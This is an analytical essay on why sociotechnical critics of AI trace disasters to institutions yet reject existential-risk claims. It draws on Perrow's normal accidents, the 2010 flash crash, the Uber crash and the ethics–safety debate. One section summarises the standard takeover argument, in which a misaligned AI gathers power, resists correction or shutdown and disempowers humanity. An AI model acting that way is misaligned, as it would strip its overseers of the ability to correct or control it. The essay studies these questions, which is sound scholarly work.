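# Why sociotechnical critics of AI risk stop short of existential conclusions

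## What do sociotechnical critics study, and what conclusion do they stop short of?

Sociotechnical critics of artificial intelligence are scholars who trace AI's dangers to institutions, ownership and use, and who object to treating AI as an independent actor. Many of them draw on theories of disaster developed from studies of nuclear accidents, plane crashes and the loss of spacecraft. According to these theories, ordinary organisations with competent staff can cause catastrophes that nobody wanted, and the critics expect the same of organisations that use AI. Yet many of them reject the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. Whether these two positions conflict depends on distinctions that public debate often skips, starting with what a sociotechnical system is.

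### Machines and the people around them

A sociotechnical system is a technology plus the people, organisations, rules and incentives that make it work. The number of deaths on the road, for example, depends on cars' brakes and steering, but also on speed limits, road design, drivers' habits and manufacturers' spending on safety. The American car industry long preferred to blame reckless drivers, a view Ralph Nader attacked in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) borrows his title to make a similar complaint about AI. ("AUC", the area under the curve, is a score for how well a model performs on a test.) The paper argues that a developer can raise such scores and still know little about whether the whole system is safe once a hospital or a bank installs the model.

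The term "sociotechnical" comes from a study of a coal mine, which Chen and Metcalf (2024) recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. The mine's owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns followed. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists had founded after the Second World War, observed and interviewed the miners. The miners had previously worked their own tunnels in small, stable teams and were paid by weight, and their pride and rivalries depended on that arrangement. The new machines needed many workers at once and combined everyone's output into one anonymous figure. The machines themselves worked, but the researchers concluded that the mine would recover its efficiency only if someone treated the machines and the miners' social life as a single unit, which they called a "socio-technical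 system".

Science and technology studies (STS), which later adopted the term "sociotechnical", examines how people make and use science and technology and how technical claims gain authority. The Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker, for example, asked why some early bicycle designs survived and others disappeared. Part of the reason was disagreement over how women should behave, since the bicycle gave women a new freedom to travel and some designers set out to limit it. Chen and Metcalf point out that funding, labour conditions and peer review shape what engineers find and build, though this doesn't mean that engineers make facts up. Scholars who work on such cases tend to distrust technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. They also study visions of the future. Sheila Jasanoff uses the phrase "sociotechnical imaginaries" for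 the pictures of a good technological future that nations organise their policies around.

Organisational sociologists study how firms and agencies run dangerous technology. Diane Vaughan's best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching at low temperatures. Vaughan asked why their warnings did not stop the launch. Part of her answer was the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad has come of it yet. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, coined the term "normal accident" for an accident that a system's structure makes inevitable, however careful its operators are.

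System safety engineers share this interest. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, who defines system safety as "the management of hazards", from identifying them to controlling them. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, and a loss is whatever the people in charge have agreed they must prevent. On this view, safety is an emergent property. It arises from how the parts of a system interact, so an inspector cannot establish it by checking each part separately. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this idea to AI by counting people and institutions, along with software, as parts of the system. Kroll and colleagues give an example in which the software worked as designed. American health providers used a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, and the model used past healthcare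 costs to measure how ill someone was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure introduced it.

These fields disagree about whether some accidents are unavoidable. Perrow's term implies that they are. Kroll and colleagues cite him with approval, but they call it a misconception that famous disasters arose from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. If they are right, a better organisation could have prevented much of what happened. Assuming that all sociotechnical scholars believe disaster is unavoidable would therefore make their views on AI seem more inconsistent than they are.

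### Four outcomes

People who argue about an AI "catastrophe" often have different events in mind.

A large accident kills or injures many people, or stops services they depend on. Bhopal and Chernobyl are the usual examples. Even after a terrible accident, the surrounding society still functions and can hold an inquiry and rewrite the rules.

Societal collapse goes much further. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. *Climate Endgame* uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food. With today's population, that would mean about two billion deaths and six billion survivors.

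Permanent loss of human control is harder to picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The loss is permanent only if regaining control is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on that difference, and adds that even an irreversible loss need not kill everyone. People might survive under a dystopian order or at the margins of a world they no longer run. Some researchers describe gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could also cause the loss deliberately by releasing highly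 autonomous systems.

"Loss of control" also has a less drastic meaning in engineering, which is easy to confuse with the existential one. In Leveson's method, analysts model an organisation as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits, and control is lost whenever the process leaves those limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents this engineering sense alongside the one used in writing on existential risk. A chemical plant overheating for an hour would count as a loss of control in the engineering sense, though it would not end human self-government.

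Extinction needs no definition beyond the obvious one: no human beings remain.

An outcome is existential if humanity can never recover from it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He considered a world war with conventional weapons or a decade-long Nazi-style Reich "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. Extinction therefore counts as existential, and so does permanent loss of control, at least if it leaves humanity with drastically worse prospects, as most writers on the subject assume it would. A large accident does not count, and a social collapse counts only if nobody can ever rebuild, a condition that Barrett and colleagues state explicitly.

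Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, researchers concerned with fairness and present harm sometimes call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Two people can therefore disagree about "existential risk from AI" while talking about different things.

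### Disasters with and without an adversary

The standard argument for existential risk from AI starts by supposing that developers build systems better than people at planning, science and persuasion. Human aims are hard to specify in full, so such a system may be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from human ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and influence, and harder to reach if somebody switches the system off. The system therefore has reasons to gather power and resist correction, even if it has no hostility towards people. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and humanity loses control or dies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established organisation, holds the strong form of this view. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote its prediction that a misaligned superintelligence would act to "disempower and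 wipe out humanity", either directly or as a side effect.

Each step is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between AI systems having the capabilities to undermine human control and having a propensity to use them, and it records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026, it found that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could cite newer research on behaviour that undermines control and on highly autonomous agents in cyber operations.

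In Kroll and colleagues' account of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank's own risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond portfolio, and responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors ran, and it collapsed. Everyone involved had wanted the bank to prosper. A systemic catastrophe is a very large harm that arises in this way, from interactions among the parts of a system without any part intending it. An AI model could be one of those parts, such as a credit score or a trading tool, and contribute to the harm without having any goals. This is why sociotechnical critics object to the agentic framing, which describes AI as an actor whose goals may conflict with human ones. They argue that it directs attention to the machine's intentions when the cause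 may be elsewhere in the system, such as in a bonus scheme.

The presence or absence of an adversary determines how a disaster comes about, but not how large it is. Debate tends to link the two, associating rogue machines with extinction and muddled organisations with accidents. This pairing has roots in how researchers divide their work. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) matched three subfields of AI research with the danger each focuses on: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for the study of autonomous machines that work alongside people. The paper also observed that engineering disciplines seldom concern themselves with humanity's survival. The pairing is not logically necessary. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, describes accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller AI harms compound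 until recovery is no longer possible.

The same division separates two research communities. AI ethics focuses on fairness, power and present harm and draws partly on STS, while AI safety focuses on controlling advanced systems. Bristow and colleagues think the communities differ partly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, which people in AI ethics tend to regard as a negligible risk for the foreseeable future. They also call the two-camp picture a caricature, since many researchers belong to both communities or to neither.

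### The puzzle

Sociotechnical critics hold that complex systems produce disasters nobody intends, and that the cause lies more in the structure of the system than in any faulty part. Commercial pressure is hurrying AI into such systems in healthcare, policing and finance. These critics nevertheless reject existential concern about AI.

Kroll and colleagues fit this pattern almost exactly. They list constant rush, the suppression of bad news and misdirected incentives among the preconditions of disaster, find these throughout the technology industry, and write of the need to prevent "large-scale crises". In the same article they "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", whether people imagine AI itself as the catastrophe or worry about machines that nobody has built yet, and especially where such talk distracts from systems already in use. They are objecting to a way of framing risk, which does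 not commit them to answering no and is compatible with several views about how bad things could get.

If complex systems produce disasters and AI is entering those systems, then AI will be involved in disasters, perhaps very large ones. An existential conclusion also requires that one of these disasters could reach all of humanity and that nobody could undo it afterwards. A critic can doubt either premise without contradiction. The step from "my theory does not show this" to "this is not a serious concern" still needs explaining, since the critics' tools do not require it. Barrett and colleagues, using Leveson's method, list human extinction among the losses an analyst may try to prevent, though they concede that nobody yet knows whether their framework would fit an AI of superhuman ability.

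Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Some would justify the critics in stopping short of existential conclusions, while others would only explain why they do.

- The inference fails. Accidents in plants, aircraft and banks may give no support to conclusions about the whole species, in which case the critics are right to stop.
- Few people hold both views. The tension may come largely from attributing to one imaginary scholar what different scholars believe. Chen and Metcalf, who defend the sociotechnical approach, mention "the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity" among the effects of AI that regulators are trying to reduce, and do not wave it away. Plenty of those who do dismiss extinction, for their part, have no theory of accidents.
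- The theories have a scale ceiling, a limit that a discipline's methods and cases set on the size of disaster it can describe or defend.
- The critics want to keep responsibility on people and firms, and fear that talk of AI as an actor lets them escape it.
- They distrust forecasts of powerful AI, and so never grant the capabilities from which the standard argument starts.
- The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety has hardened positions on both sides. Part of that quarrel is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms.

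## What catastrophes do sociotechnical theories predict?

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents began with the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, when a nuclear reactor lost its cooling and over half of its core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow traces the accident to four failures. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

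Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed guide to Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, retells the sequence. Water, perhaps a cup of it, leaked from a seal and probably caused a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the pumps' valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that might have revealed this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command. All this took thirteen seconds. The open valve then drained coolant for 140 minutes, and the operators, following standard procedure, cut back the emergency water that the core needed.

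### Complexity and coupling

Perrow concluded that even a company that tried much harder would eventually have had such an accident, because of two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has this property because a fault in either process can disturb both. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a failure spreads quickly to the next part, with little slack for recovery. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since someone else can take an absent teacher's class.

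Perrow plotted the two properties against each other and expected the worst trouble where both are high.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but engineers can understand it because it results from a broken component. Perrow called this a component failure accident. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate. Perrow considered system accidents inevitable, but not common, in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He counted a tenth of these as accidents, and 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents as system accidents, or 15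 to 30 a year.

Better management has trouble making a system safe when it is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control because failures spread too fast for people to confer, but complexity requires decentralised control because only operators on the spot can make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both.

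Extra safety equipment can also cause accidents, since each device is one more part that may fail and affect the others. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet that did not appear on the blueprints. The sheet tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system also helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl.

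### Victims and remedies

Perrow used "high-risk" for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions. He divided their victims into four classes: operators and other workers on site; passengers and other users, who usually accept some of the risk; bystanders, such as people living under a flight path; and fetuses and future generations, whom radiation or toxic chemicals may injure. Perrow found the risks to the fourth class the hardest to justify, because its members bear much of the burden and get no benefit. Counting future generations as victims extends the harm far into the future, but it also assumes that they will exist.

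Perrow weighed a technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of doing without it, so he could judge a technology dangerous and still not call for abandoning it if the alternatives cost too much. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict DNA research and some marine transport, and tolerate but improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

In December 1984, the year the book appeared, a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released a cloud of toxic gas that killed, by Perrow's figures, between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow found the record surprisingly reassuring, because hundreds of chemical plants had had the same potential for decades and there had been only one Bhopal. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. They were less deadly because other conditions were missing,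 such as an unlucky wind and people living nearby in flimsy housing with no warning. Perrow also decided that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The most famous disasters therefore give his claim of inevitability less support than its reputation suggests.

Perrow changed his view further after the year 2000, when engineers had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together around the world. Repairs prevented many of these failures, and those that did occur stayed isolated, so Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He wrote that his theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely linked to other systems. He still expected new threats from genetic engineering and from computer crashes in an increasingly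 connected world.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Perrow listed global financial markets among the newer risky systems. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary.

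Traders were already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Many of the early buyers were probably high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed and avoid holding large positions. They soon began selling as well, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

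In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the E-Mini had lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, which according to CNNMoney (2010) briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

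At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in E-Mini futures by halting trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. CME Group, the exchange's owner, reported that the contract then rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timings support its account. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were climbing, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping.

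Other safeguards made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could investigate. This made sense for each firm, but many paused at once. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms then withdrew from the market altogether. For some shares, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had started. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled those trades after the market closed. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down.

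The case belongs in the top right-hand corner of Perrow's chart. The programs formed feedback loops, trading volume misrepresented how many real buyers there were, and everything moved too fast for people to follow. The halt worked because it loosened the coupling. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, found "no one culprit" in his statement *Crash Cart*. But the fund could have sold more slowly. For an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In 2010 it sold that number in twenty minutes.

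### Organisations that seldom fail

Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with few accidents. Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied several that they called high-reliability organisations, among them two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and teams of firefighters. They attributed the good safety records to leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance, to constant learning from near misses, and to backup equipment and staff. They also found that authority could move between senior leaders and front-line staff as the situation required, which is a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control.

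Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the organisations in these studies ran loosely coupled systems, which Perrow would expect to be safe. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather.

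The same paper finds Perrow too pessimistic. His argument that safety measures add complexity applies to redundancy (adding backup parts), but engineers can also replace a hazardous material or simplify a design. They also don't need to foresee every accident, just as ships carry lifeboats although nobody can list every way a ship might sink. On this view, society can usually reduce the danger by accepting less efficiency, so how much risk remains is partly a political choice. This is a strong reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but only where somebody has the power and the will to make that trade.

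In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested which of the two theories better explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system. According to Perrow, high-reliability theory explained them less well. Sagan found that the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, or drew the wrong lessons, because group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. He later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

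Perrow was an interested party, but the historical record does contain alarming coincidences. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes a false alert in 1979, when data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The United States took the first steps towards retaliation against a nonexistent Soviet attack. No war followed, and a defender of high reliability theory could say that the safeguards worked. The evidence on nuclear weapons consists of near misses, and neither theory gives the probability that the next one will lead to war.

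### Dangers people already knew about

Both theories focus on systems already in use, and *Machine Failing* argues that this misses much of what goes wrong with software. During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that struck an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The developers knew too little about how soldiers used the system. This was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because its cause was well understood.

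Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" also explains disasters preceded by warnings, such as Challenger. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after insulating foam struck it, and Ohio University's review finds similar reasoning in that case. Foam had hit several earlier shuttles without destroying them, which seemed reassuring, but so few flights showed only that the risk of loss was probably below one in five. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and that NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers allowing flights despite unresolved problems.

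Perrow would judge when to worry by looking at how a system is built. Someone following Vaughan would also look at the system's history of exceptions, and would not take a long run without disaster as proof of safety.

### The same theories applied to AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, was early to bring Perrow's vocabulary to AI governance. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), he counts AI among the technologies that can disrupt rules that used to work, because they spread rapidly across sectors or have to operate under competition. The people who deploy such a technology then have to balance caution against performance while they are still finding out where the safe limits lie.

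The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how these pressures can combine. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports and other documents on the crash. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and each time it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a function meant to reduce false alarms then delayed any action for one second.

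Uber relied on a human operator to catch such failures. She looked away from the road for about a third of the journey, and her phone was streaming a television programme. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no system for monitoring their attention and no dedicated safety manager for its tests. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

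Macrae groups the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people know) and cultural. This framework is useful because an investigation that follows it has to look beyond the distracted operator or the faulty software. However, its evidence comes from one crash that killed one person, and it is meant to help people learn from failures after they happen.

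Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied Perrow's chart to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* They rated the AI models of the time as highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products passed one model's output to another. They expected coupling to increase and concluded that a normal accident was "only a matter of time". They also added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain a model, whereas few people can build a reactor. Incompleteness means that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. They suggested loosening the coupling, for instance with a screen that asks the driver to confirm before a language model operates a car's controls.

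Yet the same paper says, "we do not assume any fatal risks in AI any time soon", on the grounds that AI systems were highly specialised and could not take on tasks they were not designed for. That judgement dates from 2022, when the paper was submitted with GPT-3, an early large language model, as its example of a complex system. It does not describe the general-purpose systems and autonomous agents of 2026. Even in 2022 it fitted poorly with the evidence, since the paper itself mentions a person in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations, and Herzberg had died in 2018. Nothing in Perrow's theory supported the reassurance, which came from an assumption about what AI could do.

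The paper also departs from Perrow on policy. He was willing to abandon a technology altogether, but Bianchi and colleagues write that abandoning AI "is not an option", because the economy's future and many hopes for a better one depend on it. Perrow would have asked for an estimate of the danger before ruling this out, and in his scheme their position amounts to setting the cost of alternatives so high that no level of danger would justify giving AI up.

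### Frequency, cause and size

| Theory | How often | Main cause | Size of harm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow: normal accidents | Rare, but inevitable in time | Failures that interact in a complex, tightly coupled system | Hundreds of deaths or more, if other conditions coincide | Whether separate systems could fail together |
| High reliability | Very rare in well-run organisations | Lapses in learning, training or priorities | No general estimate | Whether it holds for complex, tightly coupled systems |
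| Sagan: nuclear weapons | Accidents and near misses recur | Limited understanding, group interests, added safeguards | Potentially nuclear war | The odds that a near miss becomes a war |
| Vaughan: normalization of deviance | No fixed rate | People come to accept warning signs | A spacecraft and its crew, in her best-known case | How much larger such a disaster could be |
| Macrae: five domains | No rate | Weaknesses across technology and organisation | One death, in his case | Whether the framework fits larger disasters |
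| Bianchi and colleagues: AI accidents | "Only a matter of time" | Complex models that become tightly coupled | Nothing fatal soon, as they saw it in 2022 | The harm that more capable systems could do |

Sociotechnical theories explain the causes of catastrophes much more than their size. A stuck valve or a misplaced training tape can start a disaster, but its scale depends on what the system contains, such as poisonous gas or nuclear warheads, and on how many people are within reach. The scale of an AI accident would depend on how much power people give AI systems and how many other systems rely on them. An accident theorist has to learn both from other sources before saying how bad an AI accident could be, let alone whether it could lead to extinction.

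## What reasons do the critics give for rejecting extinction claims?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a ban on superintelligent AI, and a Republican congresswoman, Anna Paulina Luna, asked for a special session of the House. UnHerd (2026) reported that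 in Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill one day earlier to prohibit developing such systems.

Many critics of the AI industry think the alarm about extinction is misguided. Oldenburg and Papyshev group them as "critical AI scholars", who reject speculative futures and emphasise surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. But their reasons differ. Some believe the extinction claims are false, while others think the question is badly posed. Some would reserve the word "existential" for threats that people already face, and some fear an enormous disaster, though not one caused by rogue machines. Several hold more than one of these positions.

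### Extinction claims are false

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist formerly at Google who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast interview from November, she described telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she says she is not the person they should ask. She seems to think that whoever predicts a machine god has the burden of proof. That is a good reason not to accept the prediction, but a weaker reason to call it false.

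Gebru spends more time on why people make the claim. She says the billionaires who fund AI have warned about it ever since they got involved, and are implying that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if somebody else does. She connected the latest warnings to defence contracts and to the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, but also said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to list. Self-interested warnings may still be correct, and her explanation is hard to test because it fits both listing and not listing. It also fits Coxon poorly, since he left his job and accused his employers of recklessness.

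Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI's training data, made the best-known earlier statement of this position. Their *Scientific American* article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, responded to a sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They dismissed "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue and destroying humanity". The harms they considered real included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers.

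Bender and Hanna gave two reasons. They wrote that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason, and that claims of intelligence in GPT-4 appeared in papers from companies that would not let outsiders examine the training data. The second complaint was fair, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model had already seen the problems it solved. Their confidence that extinction is a fantasy depends on the first claim, which is a judgement about what machines can do.

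Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to a different step in the standard argument, the assumption that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

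Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at a management school in Tunis, took a more empirical approach in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He checked each step in the argument from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment against the record of 2023 to 2025. The method is sensible, but its results go out of date quickly, and his record ends before the events of 2026. UnHerd doubted that even a superintelligence would finish off a species that had survived famines, plagues and ice ages. But none of those could anticipate what people would do next, as a superintelligence might. Past survival is also weak evidence, because any species able to cite it must have survived so far.

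### The question is badly posed

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. He went further in the magazine Prospect, writing that the real counter-argument was "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". In his account, the industry has set the terms of debate with the help of old stories about artificial beings, from *Frankenstein* to *Terminator*, and of a belief that technical advance is practically a law of nature, which STS scholars would recognise as technological determinism.

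In Ball's article, Bender laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball explains that journalists believe industry insiders uncritically, whether they promise wonders or warn of doom, and ignore critics or label them sceptics. Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter technology companies' growing power.

Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, is the only prominent critic in this dispute who works in STS. In the passage that Ball quotes, he writes that if governments build regulations around a "future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies" and give up on governing the technology that already exists. In a 2023 column, Stilgoe described the alternative he was working on, a £31 million British research programme that he helped to lead. It aimed to direct AI towards social goals instead of leaving it to scientists' excitement or companies'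 search for profit. The word "fantasy" suggests that he also thinks the extinction claims are false. But his stated reason is that regulators would neglect existing technology, and that concern would carry some weight even if the risk were real but remote.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions of risk "from AI", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what exactly the hazard is supposed to be. Jascha Bareis and his team reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), they found bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. A search restricted to peer-reviewed papers misses much AI safety research, which often appears as preprints or company reports. If the literature really is this weak, readers should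 distrust all its estimates, including the low ones, so its weakness does not show that the risk is negligible.

Refusing to answer "Will AI kill us all?" can be right, because the question combines several kinds of system and several kinds of failure. But members of parliament who have to vote on a bill like Sobel's can't refuse in the same way, because voting either way requires some view of how likely the danger is.

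### Threats that some people already face

Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI: "isn't climate change the existential risk?" Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. Musk used "existential" to mean extinction, while Gebru used it to mean a grave danger that was already under way.

Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) applies the term "existential risk" to a lack of oversight, though the title is the broadcaster's, not Gebru's. In the interview, Gebru said that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while they lobby to police themselves. "What is actually happening," she said, "is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

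Joy Buolamwini, who wrote *Unmasking AI*, is a less clear case. Swoboda and colleagues observe that while criticising the focus on existential risk, she moves between lethal weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. They consider this unclear, and find similar looseness in Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the other side of the debate. Buolamwini may be using "existential" broadly on purpose, to include threats to a particular person or community. The word is literally accurate for someone who starves after an automated system cancels their rations. Using it this way makes a moral point about whose deaths receive attention, but doesn't change the probability that everyone dies.

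### Disaster without rogue machines

Some critics accept much of the worry. In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the computer scientist and neuroscientist Blake Richards, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues grant that AI could accidentally contribute to the deaths of "potentially even millions" of people, for example through automated nuclear weapons. They think a flawed, fairly stupid system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence is, in their view, "not an impossibility" but extremely unlikely. They want some research on it to continue, and object only to making it a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war.

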